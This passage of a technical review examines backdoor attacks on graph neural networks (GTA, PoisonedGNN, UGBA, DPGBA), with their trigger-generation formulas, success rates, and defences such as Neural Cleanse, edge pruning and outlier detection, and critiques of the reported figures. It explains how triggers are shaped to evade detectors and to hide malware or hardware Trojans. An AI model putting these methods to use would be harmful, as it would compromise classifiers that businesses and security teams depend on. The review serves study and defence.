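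The printed retention loss does not involve the trigger, and the original encoder already minimises it, with a distance of zero for every graph. A supplier who followed the formulas exactly would end up with the clean encoder and a trigger optimised to fool it, which amounts to an adversarial example. In their conference slides, Xi and colleagues describe the missing step, in which they insert triggers into graphs from the other classes and train the encoder on this poisoned set.

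### A generator instead of a pattern

GTA trains a generator that designs a trigger for each graph, based on the part of the graph that the trigger will replace. A single trigger for all graphs would fit some of them poorly and give a defender a common pattern to search for.

The generator first encodes every node $i$ as a vector $z_i$ that combines the node's features with those of its neighbours. It uses an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight each neighbour should get. The generator then decides which nodes to connect and what features to give them:

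$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(W_c z_i, W_c z_j) \geq 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

The parameters $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$ are learned, and $\sigma$ keeps the new features in a suitable range. Two nodes get an edge when the angle between their transformed vectors is 60 degrees or less. The parameters are the same for every graph, but the vectors differ, so the triggers do too. An accomplice therefore needs access to the generator, or to somebody willing to run it, to set off a GTA backdoor, whereas setting off a fixed backdoor only requires knowing one subgraph.

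The trigger replaces a part of the graph with the same number of nodes. To keep the change small, GTA searches for the part that needs the fewest edge additions and deletions to match the trigger. Even finding an exact copy of a subgraph inside a larger graph is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The researchers therefore adapted VF2, a search algorithm that matches nodes one at a time, to abandon a partial match once it is worse than the best complete match so far. The trigger and the choice of part depend on each other, so GTA starts from a random part and updates the two in turn.

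Xi and colleagues tested triggers of two to six nodes. Larger triggers succeeded more often and slightly reduced accuracy on clean graphs, though the adaptive trigger gained less from added size than the simpler ones did. Six nodes are 38% of the average molecule in the AIDS dataset, so the larger triggers are not minor alterations. The researchers judge visibility by the change in a graph's average degree. This measure ignores node features, but GTA rewrites the features of every node in the trigger unless the attacker limits how many it may change. The reported values are also hard to interpret. For AIDS they are 0.0076 with adaptive triggers and 0.016 with complete subgraphs, yet adding a single edge to an average AIDS molecule raises its average degree by 0.13. The researchers may have scaled the measure.

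The new features might not be realistic either. For features that are never negative, GTA uses a function that removes negative values but sets no upper limit, so a trigger could contain impossibly high values. A business that computes features itself from a chemical structure would never produce such values, so that trigger could not reach its model. Android apps are the only case for which Xi and colleagues examined whether triggers can exist in real inputs.

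The idea of tailoring triggers has lasted, and the 2025 attack by Dong and colleagues uses it too.

### Passing the buyer's acceptance test

A pre-trained model may come with an output layer for its original task and a stated accuracy on that task. The retention loss covers only the supplier's sample from the business's task, perhaps 20 molecules, and does not stop the embeddings of other molecules from changing. After the alteration, the original output layer therefore no longer fits the encoder, and the model would fall short of its stated accuracy.

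The supplier can repair this by retraining the output layer on the original pre-training data. The released model then performs as claimed and passes an ordinary inspection, such as the check against a threshold $a^*$ in *BadNets*. The business will usually replace this layer with its own classifier, so the repair mainly helps get the model accepted. The original supplier has the pre-training data needed for the repair, but someone who re-uploads another group's encoder may not.

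### Results on a public encoder

The most realistic test used a public GCN that other researchers had trained on 456,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds and their biological effects. Xi and colleagues planted the backdoor in their own copy and do not suggest that the public release contained one. Taking the role of the business, they then fine-tuned the encoder together with a new one-layer classifier on 40% of the AIDS or Toxicant data. They inserted triggers into a quarter of the remaining molecules (about 300 for AIDS and 1,550 for Toxicant) and used another quarter to measure clean accuracy.

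They compared the adaptive trigger with two fixed ones. In the "complete" trigger, all nodes are connected to each other and only their features are learned, while in the "learned" trigger the connections are learned too. Each cell in this table gives the attack success rate in per cent, followed by the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Supplier's sample | Complete fixed trigger | Learned fixed trigger | Adaptive trigger |
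|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.2% (4 molecules) | 68.2 (1.3) | 77.3 (2.2) | 94.4 (1.5) |
| AIDS | 1% (20 molecules) | 92.0 (1.1) | 97.5 (1.0) | 99.0 (1.2) |
| AIDS | 5% (100 molecules) | 98.1 (0.4) | 100 (0.7) | 100 (0.3) |
| Toxicant | 0.2% (21 molecules) | 78.0 (0.7) | 78.8 (0.3) | 92.5 (0.4) |
| Toxicant | 1% (103 molecules) | 83.5 (0.6) | 86.0 (0.0) | 96.4 (0.1) |
| Toxicant | 5% (516 molecules) | 92.7 (0.3) | 94.1 (0.0) | 99.2 (0.0) |

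At the default 1%, the adaptive trigger succeeded on 99.0% of AIDS molecules and 96.4% of Toxicant molecules. Compared with systems built on the clean encoder, accuracy fell 1.2 points from 90.4% on AIDS and 0.1 points from 94.1% on Toxicant. The AIDS drop is three or four molecules out of 300, too few for a business to notice. The altered systems assigned the target class with an average confidence of 0.994 on AIDS and 0.971 on Toxicant, so a business that sent only uncertain predictions to a human reviewer would probably miss nearly all the molecules carrying the trigger.

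Adapting the trigger to each molecule helps most when the supplier has little data. With 0.2% of the data, the adaptive trigger beat the learned fixed one by 17.1 points on AIDS and 13.7 on Toxicant. With 5%, the gap was zero on AIDS and 5.1 points on Toxicant. One fixed subgraph could be enough for a supplier with a hundred AIDS molecules, but a defender might find it more easily than an adaptive trigger.

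The 0.2% result for AIDS is surprisingly strong for a generator trained on four molecules. The target class makes up a fifth of that dataset, so a random draw of four would contain none of its members 41% of the time. The attack loss requires at least one, so the researchers presumably made sure the sample included one. A generator that works on hundreds of new molecules after training on so few may have learned a fairly crude change that moves almost any molecule towards the target class.

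The trigger might also work to some extent on a clean encoder. The supplier optimises it by gradient descent, much as an attacker would optimise an adversarial example, and the main results don't include a success rate for the same triggers on an unaltered model. The researchers always chose the smallest class as the target, which makes chance successes less likely than in the experiments by Zhang's team on COLLAB, where the target was the largest class. But the triggers could still be acting as adversarial examples, so it is unclear how much of the 99.0% comes from altering the encoder.

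Some of the headline figures combine different settings. In the preprint's abstract, Xi and colleagues claim a success rate above 99.2% and an accuracy drop below 0.3% on public encoders, based on results for a supplier with 5% of the data. In the introduction, they claim over 91.4% success and an accuracy drop of less than 1.4% across all cases. The 91.4% comes from a test with an encoder trained on Toxicant and a supplier with 0.2% of the AIDS data, where accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The 1.4-point drop comes from the same pair of datasets when the supplier had 1% of the AIDS data, and the success rate in that test was 98.0%.

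They also tested encoders they had trained themselves, again giving the supplier 1% of the data. GTA succeeded every time on fingerprints and malware, and accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.0 points respectively. The malware graphs record which functions in a program call each other and average 606 nodes, so a trigger of a few nodes can control the prediction for a graph a hundred times its size. With an encoder trained on the AIDS dataset and adapted to Toxicant, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

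Xi and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that encoders which transfer well to new tasks tend to be more vulnerable. At the 1% setting, both fixed triggers worked better on the public encoder than on the small ones. The adaptive trigger, which they recommend, gained a percentage point on AIDS but fell from 99.8% to 96.4% on Toxicant, so the conclusion does not hold for that attack.

### Other classifiers and the business's own training

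Xi and colleagues tested whether the backdoor still worked with other classifiers by replacing the one-layer network with three standard alternatives. Naive Bayes estimates how likely each class is from the separate coordinates of the embedding, while random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees. The figures below come from their slides, which don't give the dataset or the size of the supplier's sample for this experiment. The accuracy drop is again in brackets.

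| Trigger | Naive Bayes | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fixed | 87.7 (1.5) | 85.8 (0.9) | 82.5 (0.6) |
| Learned fixed | 92.4 (0.9) | 88.0 (0.9) | 89.3 (0.6) |
| Adaptive | 99.5 (0.7) | 90.1 (0.6) | 94.0 (0.6) |

The attack works with all three classifiers, as expected if the encoder places molecules with triggers among real members of the target class. The lower rate with random forests suggests that the match is imperfect and that some classifiers separate the two groups better than others. None of these classifiers can pass gradients back to the encoder, so the encoder presumably stayed fixed in this experiment. The results on the public encoder are therefore better evidence that the attack survives fine-tuning, because there the business adjusted every weight on 800 AIDS or 4,126 Toxicant molecules.

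Clean fine-tuning leaves the backdoor largely intact because clean molecules contain no trigger, so the business's data doesn't train the encoder to respond to one differently. The retention loss also helps by making the altered encoder place clean molecules roughly where the original would, which leaves fine-tuning little extra to correct. Xi and colleagues also point to the size of current GNNs, whose millions of parameters let them memorise triggers without harming ordinary predictions.

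In the traffic-sign test by Gu and colleagues, a backdoor prepared for American signs was much weaker after retraining on Swedish ones. GTA's backdoor holds up better, probably in large part because the supplier trains on samples from the business's own task. More data or longer fine-tuning might still weaken it, and it is unclear whether a backdoor would survive fine-tuning in newer encoders trained on many kinds of graph.

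Xi and colleagues later released a lightweight version of their attack, *GraphBackdoor*, which makes the case for embeddings over labels less clear. It optimises labels, and they report that it works about as well. It also replaces the attention network with a simple aggregation of the graph's matrices, and it can put the trigger in a fixed region instead of searching for a similar subgraph. By default it poisons 10% of the training graphs with five-node triggers. An attacker using this version has a classifier to train against, so similar success would not show that label matching also works against a classifier the attacker has never seen.

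The researchers encourage others to use this version to compare new attacks or develop defences. A later result labelled "GTA" may therefore come from a somewhat different attack than the one in the paper, which could explain part of the variation in later studies. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, for example, an adaptive trigger succeeded only 38.0% of the time on DBLP_v1, although the dataset and the limits on the attacker also differed.

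### Node classification on Bitcoin and Facebook

For node classification, Xi and colleagues assume the supplier knows more. It has the entire graph and the classifier, so no data fraction applies, and it can optimise labels directly. Its goal is also more ambitious, since replacing one chosen subgraph with the trigger should give every unlabelled node within $K$ steps the target label. $K$ is the number of rounds in the GNN, so the trigger cannot affect nodes farther away.

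The researchers labelled 20% of the nodes in each network and attacked 100 randomly chosen subgraphs. On the Bitcoin network of 5,664 transactions, 89.7% of the nodes within reach received the target label with the adaptive trigger, compared with 68.6% with the learned fixed trigger and 52.1% with the complete one. Accuracy on the other unlabelled nodes fell by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 points respectively. On a network of 12,539 Facebook pages, the success rates were 69.1%, 59.6% and 42.6%, and accuracy fell by 2.4, 2.9 and 4.0 points.

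These rates are lower than those for molecules partly because many of the counted nodes lie outside the trigger. Their features and most of their connections stay the same, and the trigger can influence them only through their neighbours. Facebook may be harder to attack because its features are all 0 or 1, which limits the changes the generator can make. On Bitcoin, the adaptive trigger beat the learned fixed one by 21.1 points, a larger lead than on either molecule dataset at 1%. The researchers suggest that large networks vary more from place to place, so adapting the trigger to its surroundings helps more. But on Facebook the lead was 9.5 points, less than on Toxicant.

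### Why Neural Cleanse found nothing

Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse in 2019 as a way to inspect image classifiers for backdoors without knowing the trigger. For each class, the inspector searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign inputs from the other classes to that class. This pattern is fairly large for every class in a clean model, but it should be much smaller for the target class in a backdoored model, which already assigns inputs containing the trigger to that class. The inspector then uses a statistical test to look for a class whose pattern is unusually small.

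Xi and colleagues adapted this method to graphs by reconstructing a trigger for each class and measuring how much it changed the graphs. They gave the reconstructed trigger the same two forms as their fixed triggers. In either form, the inspector searches for one pattern that works on all graphs, but a GTA encoder need not have one. The generator makes a separate trigger for each graph, and one molecule's trigger may have little effect on another molecule. The inspection failed to expose GTA, probably because a pattern that worked on all graphs would have to be much larger, so the target class would no longer stand out. The search is also harder on graphs than on images, since an edge is either present or absent and an inspector cannot adjust it gradually like the brightness of a pixel.

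Datasets with two classes pose a separate problem. The original Neural Cleanse scores each class by how far its pattern size is from the median, scaled by the typical distance from that median. With two classes, both are always equally far from the median, so each scores about 0.67, well below the usual alarm threshold of 2. If the adapted version kept this rule, it could not have flagged a backdoor in models trained on AIDS, Toxicant or the malware data, even with a fixed trigger.

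A defender could instead look for a separate small change to each graph that alters the model's prediction. Finding such changes would not prove that anyone had planted a backdoor, because they exist for clean models too, as adversarial examples show.

GTA may be easier to detect from the graph embeddings, because it varies the trigger but moves every altered graph towards the same class. *No Matter What You Do* (2024) presents a defence based partly on this regularity. On a model backdoored with GTA, the similarity between graph embeddings was 0.471 without triggers and 0.793 with them. The defence uses this similarity and an explanation method to recover likely triggers, then trains the model to stop responding to them. The defender has to set the number of nodes in the trigger in advance, but does not need to assume that every graph contains the same trigger.

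## Whether a trigger can exist in a real app, circuit or transaction

Most of the attacks described so far edit a graph directly, which a customer of a deployed classifier can seldom do. The customer submits an app, a chip design or a payment, and the business's own software computes the graph from it. An attacker therefore has to change the app, design or payment so that the trigger appears in the graph, and some triggers may be impossible to produce this way.

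### Two conditions for a real trigger

The objects make up the input space, also called the problem space, and the graphs computed from them make up the graph space. Let $\pi$ be the software that turns an object $z$ into a graph. The attacker needs an altered object $z'$ for which

$$\pi(z') = m\big(\pi(z); g_t\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau(z') = \tau(z) \ \text{ for every test } \tau$$

A trigger must produce a graph that a real app, circuit or transaction could have. The altered object must also keep its function, so malware, for example, must still do its damage. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) gives the same two requirements for attacks on app classifiers.

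*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why the first condition is hard to meet. For software, there is usually no way to reverse $\pi$. Many programs can share one graph, some graphs match no program, and there is no gradient to follow from the graph to the code. Changing the code may also alter the graph in unwanted ways. The paper uses a set of tests for the second condition, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. The object should also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change should survive ordinary preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code.

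That work is about adversarial examples, but a trigger in a live input faces the same constraints. Planting a backdoor does have one advantage over attacking a clean model, because the attacker can first work out which changes are feasible and then train the model to respond to them, instead of relying on weaknesses the model already has.

Malware must still work after a trigger is inserted, which rules out the usual way of inserting one. *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023) notes that removing nodes or edges from a program's graph would change what the program does. The attack by Zhang's team and the standard version of GTA both replace part of the graph, which usually removes some edges. Attacks that alter only the graph are also harder to evaluate. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of how to evade malware detectors, could not test one earlier attack against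 a detector that reads a program's raw bytes, because that attack produces only altered graphs, not a program.

### Android apps that still run

Xi and colleagues tested GTA under input-space constraints on 211 Android apps, some benign and some malicious. Each app's graph shows which methods call which others, and has 5,737 nodes on average. They allowed only changes that should not affect the app's behaviour, so every original call stayed in place and any added calls had no effect. GTA could change only the graph's connections in one setting, while in the other it could also increase, but not decrease, some node features, which counted certain instructions. For comparison, they also ran GTA without these constraints.

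| | Clean model's accuracy | Success, constrained | Success, unconstrained | Accuracy drop, constrained | Accuracy drop, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology only | 95.3% | 94.3% | 97.2% | 0.9 points | 0.0 points |
| Topology and features | 98.1% | 96.2% | 100% | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |

The constraints reduced the attack's success by 2.9 points with topology only and by 3.8 points with features. These gaps probably represent very few apps. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of apps out of 106, which is half the dataset. If those 106 apps were the test set, the constraints made the attack fail on three more apps with topology only and four more with features.

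A test set of 106 would also have included many apps already in the target class, since only 109 of the 211 were outside it. If all six failures in the constrained topology-only test were among the roughly 55 test apps from the other class, the success rate on those apps would be about 89%. That is still high, but the experiment is too small to measure precisely how much the constraints reduce the success rate.

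The researchers also checked repackaged apps by hand. They installed the apps on a device and tested their functions, recomputed the graph to confirm that the added calls were still there, and ran the affected methods to look for crashes or errors. The apps passed all three checks, which is good evidence that these triggers can exist in working software.

It is less certain that the triggers would survive preprocessing. Xi and colleagues admit that someone who decompiled an app might identify the added calls and remove them. A business that removes code that has no effect before computing the graph might also remove the trigger, without knowing that its model has a backdoor. The rates of 94.3% and 96.2% are the best available estimates for an app classifier that does no such cleaning. GTA's 100% success on Windows malware, by contrast, came from unconstrained edits. The Android result makes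 a similar attack on Windows programs plausible, but doesn't show how often it would succeed.

### Chip designs that compute the same result

A circuit has stricter rules than an app, because a randomly added connection can make the circuit impossible to manufacture. In *PoisonedGNN*, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2023) used the method of Zhang's team to insert a random subgraph into a small benchmark circuit, and the result was no longer a valid circuit. Such edits can, for example, make two components drive the same wire, which the rules forbid.

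The attacks targeted two kinds of classifier used in hardware security. GNN4TJ is designed to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious additions to a chip design that leak secrets or disrupt its operation. It turns the design's source code into a graph of how data flow through the circuit and labels the graph as infected or clean. GNN4IP is designed to detect stolen designs. It computes embeddings for two circuits and reports piracy if the embeddings are similar enough.

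The trigger in *PoisonedGNN* inverts all the bits of one of the circuit's outputs an even number of times. The inversions cancel out, so the circuit computes the same result, but its graph gains a distinctive chain of nodes. The paper rejects a simpler design that adds a constant and then subtracts it. That design also preserves the result, but in the paper's example only one of eight bits ever changed, so tools that search for unused circuitry might detect it.

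#### Who could carry out the attack

The attack needs an outside company that trains the detector and an accomplice who later submits a circuit. The accomplice would be a vendor selling ready-made circuit blocks to the chip designer if the aim is to hide a Trojan, or a foundry or end user who has stolen a design if the aim is to hide piracy. A chip designer that vets its block vendors and its model trainer separately could miss a link between a vendor and the trainer.

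#### Results on piracy and Trojans

To test the attack on piracy detection, the researchers used 74 circuits derived from three base designs, which gave 2,701 pairs. The clean detector classified every pair in the test set correctly. With a trigger 2% of the circuit's size, the attack's success rate rose from 67.4% with 10% of the training data poisoned to 100% with 60% poisoned. With a trigger 20% of the circuit's size and 20% of the training data poisoned, every attack succeeded and accuracy on clean pairs stayed at 100%. These amounts of poisoning are large, but a hired trainer has no particular reason to keep them small. Since all the pairs come from three designs, it is unclear how well the attack would work on other designs.

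The three Trojan test sets contained only five circuits based on an encryption circuit, five based on a microcontroller and eight based on a serial port. The clean detectors averaged 82.5% accuracy. This table averages the backdoored detectors' results over the three test sets and over poisoning levels of 15%, 20% and 25%.

| Trigger size, as a share of the circuit | Attack success rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
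|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.1% | 56.7% |
| 30% | 100% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 100% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 78.1% |

With the smallest trigger, accuracy fell by almost 26 points, enough for many buyers to reject the detector. Much of the attack's apparent success may not depend on the trigger. In a separate test by Alrahis and colleagues, a detector that labelled every circuit Trojan-free scored 20%, 20% and 12.5%, so each test set must contain just one clean circuit. Most of the backdoored detectors' errors without a trigger must therefore be missed Trojans. The researchers also don't report how a clean detector responds to circuits with the trigger.

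A trigger half the size of the circuit avoids most of the accuracy loss, but is harder to hide. For the encryption circuit, with about 14,000 nodes, it would have some 7,000 nodes that together do nothing. The researchers argue that the buyer of a circuit block doesn't know how large the original was, so couldn't detect the trigger from size alone. An engineer reading the source code might still wonder about a long series of inversions.

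The trigger also disappears when standard design software optimises the circuit. The researchers processed designs with and without it and got identical lists of gates, so the finished chip would contain the Trojan but no trace of the trigger. This helps the attacker hide evidence, but a designer might also defend against the attack by optimising a suspicious circuit before running the detector. The researchers leave triggers that would survive optimisation to future work. *PoisonedGNN* shows that a working circuit can carry a trigger, but its 100% rates on Trojans are too uncertain to apply to a commercial detector, especially one that examines optimised designs.

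### The cost of realistic constraints

Both triggers above consist of additions that do nothing. A molecule has no equivalent of an idle function call, because adding an atom or bond makes it a different molecule. ABARC, a 2025 attack by Dong and colleagues, alters node features but not edges, and uses three constraints to try to keep the changes reasonable. The altered graph's features must be similar enough to the original's, each new value must lie within the range found in the graph, and a whole-number feature, such as atomic number, must remain a whole number.

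ABARC's high success rates depend on a fairly loose definition of similarity between the old and new features. It measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between them, with each set of features listed as one long vector. The default threshold is 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. At this setting, 97% to 99% of attacks on molecules in the AIDS dataset succeeded, depending on the architecture. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.3 towards 0.99, success fell noticeably on the graph-classification datasets and the drop in accuracy grew.

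Even a molecule that meets all three constraints may be impossible. In the researchers' example, two atoms of a ten-atom molecule receive the same new features. Both become carbon, which is allowed, but the features include an atom's position, so both atoms end up in the same place. The similarity is 0.703, just above the 0.7 that the example requires. The researchers acknowledge that their constraints ignore valence, the number of bonds an atom can form, and that ABARC could not achieve a high success rate if it had to respect valence. Enforcing valence, the most important constraint for molecules, would therefore probably defeat this attack.

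Restricting an attack to one kind of change may also reduce its success, though the evidence is mixed. In the same study, a version of GTA that could change only connections succeeded on 48% of molecules in the AIDS dataset with a GCN, while the full version succeeded on 99%. But the fixed-subgraph attack from Zhang's team, which also changes only connections, reached 98% in the same test.

### Molecules, fingerprints, accounts and payments

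Xi and colleagues say it is fundamentally difficult to verify that a compound exists for a given molecular graph. This matters less if the customer submits only a file describing a structure, because the molecule doesn't have to exist for the file to pass the business's checks. A check for impossible valences would be a sensible precaution. If the attacker wants to sell or use the actual compound, someone has to be able to make it, and it has to keep the property the attacker is trying to hide.

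Published experiments don't test that second condition. A six-node trigger replaces more than a third of an average molecule in the AIDS dataset, and the edited molecule may not have the original's activity or toxicity. The researchers still count a prediction as wrong if it differs from the original label. GTA's rates of 99.0% and 96.4% on the public encoder therefore apply to edited graphs and to structure files that the business does not check, but not to real compounds.

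A person can't easily change the ridges on a finger to add a trigger. The graphs in GTA's fingerprint test average about eight nodes, so even a small trigger would change much of the print. An attacker who could upload an image instead of placing a finger on a scanner would have more freedom, but would still need an image that produces the right graph. The classifier in the test also sorted prints by general shape and didn't identify people. The 100% success rate is therefore weak evidence that someone could get past a fingerprint reader.

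On a social network, an attacker can add and remove links only for accounts they control. The 82% success rate on Twitter came from rewriting the links among 13 random accounts in a fake account's network. Many of those accounts would belong to strangers, so the 82% would apply only to someone who controlled most of the accounts around the fake one. Xi and colleagues also say that later changes to the network, such as other users adding or dropping connections, may undo the attacker's work. Attaching new accounts as the trigger would be more practical, though the platform might remove them before the classifier processes them.

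Nobody can delete a recorded Bitcoin transaction or change where its money came from, so an attacker can't replace an existing subgraph as the published attacks do. The attacker can only make new payments, each of which costs a fee and ties up funds. A small trigger is still possible, such as a triangle of three transactions in which the second spends money from the first and the third spends money from both. But triangles are common in ordinary Bitcoin graphs, so they make poor triggers. A larger, more distinctive pattern would cost more to build. It would also stay on record, so a business that later learned of the trigger could search for every past use.

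On Bitcoin data, the fixed subgraph had a success rate of 78% and GTA's node-level attack had 89.7%. Both experiments let the attacker rewrite parts of the network at random, including payments between other people. Neither tested an attacker who can only make new payments, so these rates don't show how well such an attacker would do.

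## Triggers attached to single nodes in one large network

An attacker who can't rewrite other people's accounts or payments may still be able to link new ones to them. In most node-level attacks after GTA, the attacker creates a few nodes and links them to an existing node, called the host here, without changing the rest of the network. These attacks target one host at a time, whereas GTA was designed to change the labels of all the nodes nearby.

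The business trains its classifier on one large network in which only some nodes have labels. Before training, the attacker attaches triggers to a few nodes and gives those nodes the target class's label. After deployment, the attacker attaches a trigger to the node they want misclassified, such as a newly opened account. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues give the example of a social network that uses a trained model to label new users. Fake accounts can serve as trigger nodes, and attackers can supply false labels if the platform takes its labels from user reports.

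### How a few neighbours move one node

With the learned weights left out, a GCN's averaging step gives a host $v$ with $d$ neighbours the vector

$$h_v = \frac{1}{d+1}\Big(x_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u\Big)$$

If the attacker links $m$ trigger nodes to the host, each with features $g$, the result becomes

$$h'_v = \frac{(d+1)\,h_v + m\,g}{d+1+m} = h_v + \frac{m}{d+1+m}\,(g - h_v)$$

A host with $d$ neighbours and $m$ trigger links moves a fraction $m/(d+1+m)$ of the way towards the trigger. One trigger link moves a host with four neighbours a sixth of the way, and a host with 14 neighbours a sixteenth. Nodes have roughly four neighbours on average in Cora and 14 in OGB-arxiv, two citation networks that researchers often use to test such attacks.

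An attacker can compensate for a well-connected host by adding more links or by choosing features far from the host's. To move the host by one unit, a single trigger node must be six units away in the first case and 16 in the second. Poisoning reduces the distance needed, because the classifier learns to respond to smaller movements in the trigger's direction. Trigger nodes that aren't linked to the host can also contribute, because their features reach it through the linked node in the second round.

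The formula also suggests why early triggers were easy to detect. If nothing restricts the attacker's choice of $g$, the easiest way to influence the host node is to use extreme features, which stand out.

### Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes

In many networks, similar nodes tend to be linked, a property called homophily. Papers, for example, usually cite other papers on related subjects. Dai and colleagues based a simple defence on this tendency and tested it against earlier attacks. They removed the 10% of edges whose two nodes had the least similar features, measured by cosine similarity. A stricter version also discarded the labels of the nodes at either end of those edges.

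OGB-arxiv is a network of 169,343 computer-science papers in 40 subject classes. With three-node triggers attached to 2,400 host nodes in this network, GTA succeeded 94.8% of the time without a defence, 1.4% after pruning and 0.04% when the defender also discarded labels. A node-level adaptation of the 2020 random-subgraph attack succeeded 61.0%, 8.9% and 3.2% of the time in the same three conditions.

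In Dai and colleagues' results for networks without a backdoor, pruning reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points on Cora and on Flickr, a network of images, and by 3.3 on OGB-arxiv. It made almost no difference on Pubmed, another citation network. Dai and colleagues call the effect on ordinary predictions negligible, but a business that used pruning would lose this accuracy even if nobody had attacked it.

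The earlier attacks also needed many hosts. On OGB-arxiv, GTA's success rate was 37.4% with 80 hosts and 62.4% with 240. The random-subgraph attack's success rates with the same numbers of hosts were 0.06% and 1.7%.

### Triggers that resemble their hosts

Dai and colleagues designed an attack called UGBA to need fewer hosts and survive pruning. It first trains a GCN on the clean network and uses the resulting vectors to sort the unlabelled nodes of each non-target class into clusters. It then looks for typical nodes, since a trigger that works on them should also work on many similar nodes. The selection score for a node $v$ in a cluster with centre $h_c$ is

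$$m(v) = \| h_v - h_c \|_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

The second term accounts for the node's number of edges, because a false label on a well-connected node would affect many neighbours and might noticeably reduce accuracy. The paper says to take the nodes with the highest scores, but this is probably a slip, because typical nodes with few edges have the lowest scores.

A small neural network then generates a trigger from each host's features. UGBA trains this generator against a surrogate, a two-layer GCN that stands in for the business's unknown model. Let $\tilde v$ be node $v$ with its trigger attached, $V_L$ the labelled nodes, $V_P$ the poisoned hosts and $E_v$ the edges inside the trigger and between it and the host. The objective is

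$$\min_{\theta_g} \sum_{v} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde v), y_t\big) + \beta \sum_{v} \sum_{(j,k) \in E_v} \max\big(0,\; T - \cos(x_j, x_k)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(v), y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde v), y_t\big)$$

Here $\theta_g$ is the generator's parameters and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The first sum rewards triggers that produce the target label. The second penalises any trigger edge whose endpoints have a similarity below the threshold $T$, which was 0.8 for OGB-arxiv and 0.5 for the other datasets. As in GTA, the attacker alternates between training the surrogate and improving the generator.

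The experiments attached triggers of at most three nodes to 10 host nodes in Cora, 40 in Pubmed, 80 in Flickr and 160 in OGB-arxiv. The 160 hosts were less than 0.1% of all nodes in OGB-arxiv. However, only about a tenth of the nodes had labels, so hosts made up roughly 1% of the labelled nodes in OGB-arxiv and about 4% in Cora. The table gives average success rates over three architectures (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour).

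| Attack success rate (%) | GTA, no defence | GTA, pruning | GTA, pruning and discarded labels | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, pruning | UGBA, pruning and discarded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3 | 17.6 | 18.4 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 95.3 |
| Pubmed | 86.6 | 28.1 | 22.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Flickr | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 90.3 | 96.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 96.6 | 93.1 | 91.0 |

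UGBA reduced accuracy on OGB-arxiv from 65.5% to 64.1% and changed it by less than one percentage point on the other datasets. Even smaller triggers worked on OGB-arxiv when no defence was used, succeeding 83.0% of the time with one node and 98.9% with two.

The failed attacks give a rough baseline for these figures. GTA still "succeeded" on about a fifth of the Pubmed and Cora nodes after pruning, probably because the model would have given some nodes the target label anyway. Dai and colleagues drew their test nodes at random and don't report excluding those already in the target class. The baselines for Flickr and OGB-arxiv are near zero, so the results on those datasets are clearer evidence that UGBA works.

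Two existing methods, TDGIA and AGIA, attack an unpoisoned model by attaching optimised nodes to its input graph. Against a GCN with pruning, both succeeded about 77% of the time on Flickr and 66% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 99.9% and 94.1% for UGBA, which uses poisoning. The paper doesn't say whether TDGIA and AGIA had to produce the target class or any wrong label. Either way, a business with an honest supplier could still be vulnerable to attached nodes.

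### Outlier detection and triggers that match the data

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose a host and its four neighbours all have the features (1, 0). A trigger node with features (5, 8.66) has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the host, just enough to meet UGBA's usual threshold, although its vector is ten times as long. Linking the trigger to the host moves the average features of the host and its neighbours, now including the trigger, to about (1.67, 1.44), a turn of 41 degrees. A trigger with the same direction and a length of 1 would turn the average by only 9 degrees.

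Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* that UGBA's triggers have unusually large features. They tested a defence based on DOMINANT, an outlier detector that compresses a network's features and connections and then tries to reconstruct them. Nodes that it reconstructs badly are unlike most of the data. On Pubmed, with 40 poisoned hosts, removing the 3% of nodes reconstructed worst reduced GTA's success rate from 86.6% to 0 and UGBA's from 92.3% to 0, with little change in accuracy.

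The researchers probably recorded zeros because they counted every detected trigger as a failed attack, whatever label the host node then received. In the UGBA experiments, about a fifth of Pubmed nodes received the target label even when an attack failed, so the zeros would otherwise be hard to explain. The defence also removes many ordinary nodes, a loss that doesn't show up in accuracy. Three per cent of the Pubmed training graph is about 470 nodes, but 40 triggers of three nodes contain only 120, so at least 350 ordinary nodes would be removed too. A bank that dropped unusual accounts this way might discard the fraud it most wants to study.

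Zhang, Lin and colleagues then designed an attack called DPGBA whose triggers match the distribution of the real data. It trains a detector $f_d$ to distinguish real nodes from trigger nodes while the generator learns to fool it:

$$L_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big)$$

The detector maximises $L_D$ and the generator minimises it. $V_s$ contains only typical real nodes, because a generator trained on the whole network could evade the detector by imitating outliers already in the network.

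Ordinary-looking triggers are harder for the business's model to learn, so DPGBA adds two terms:

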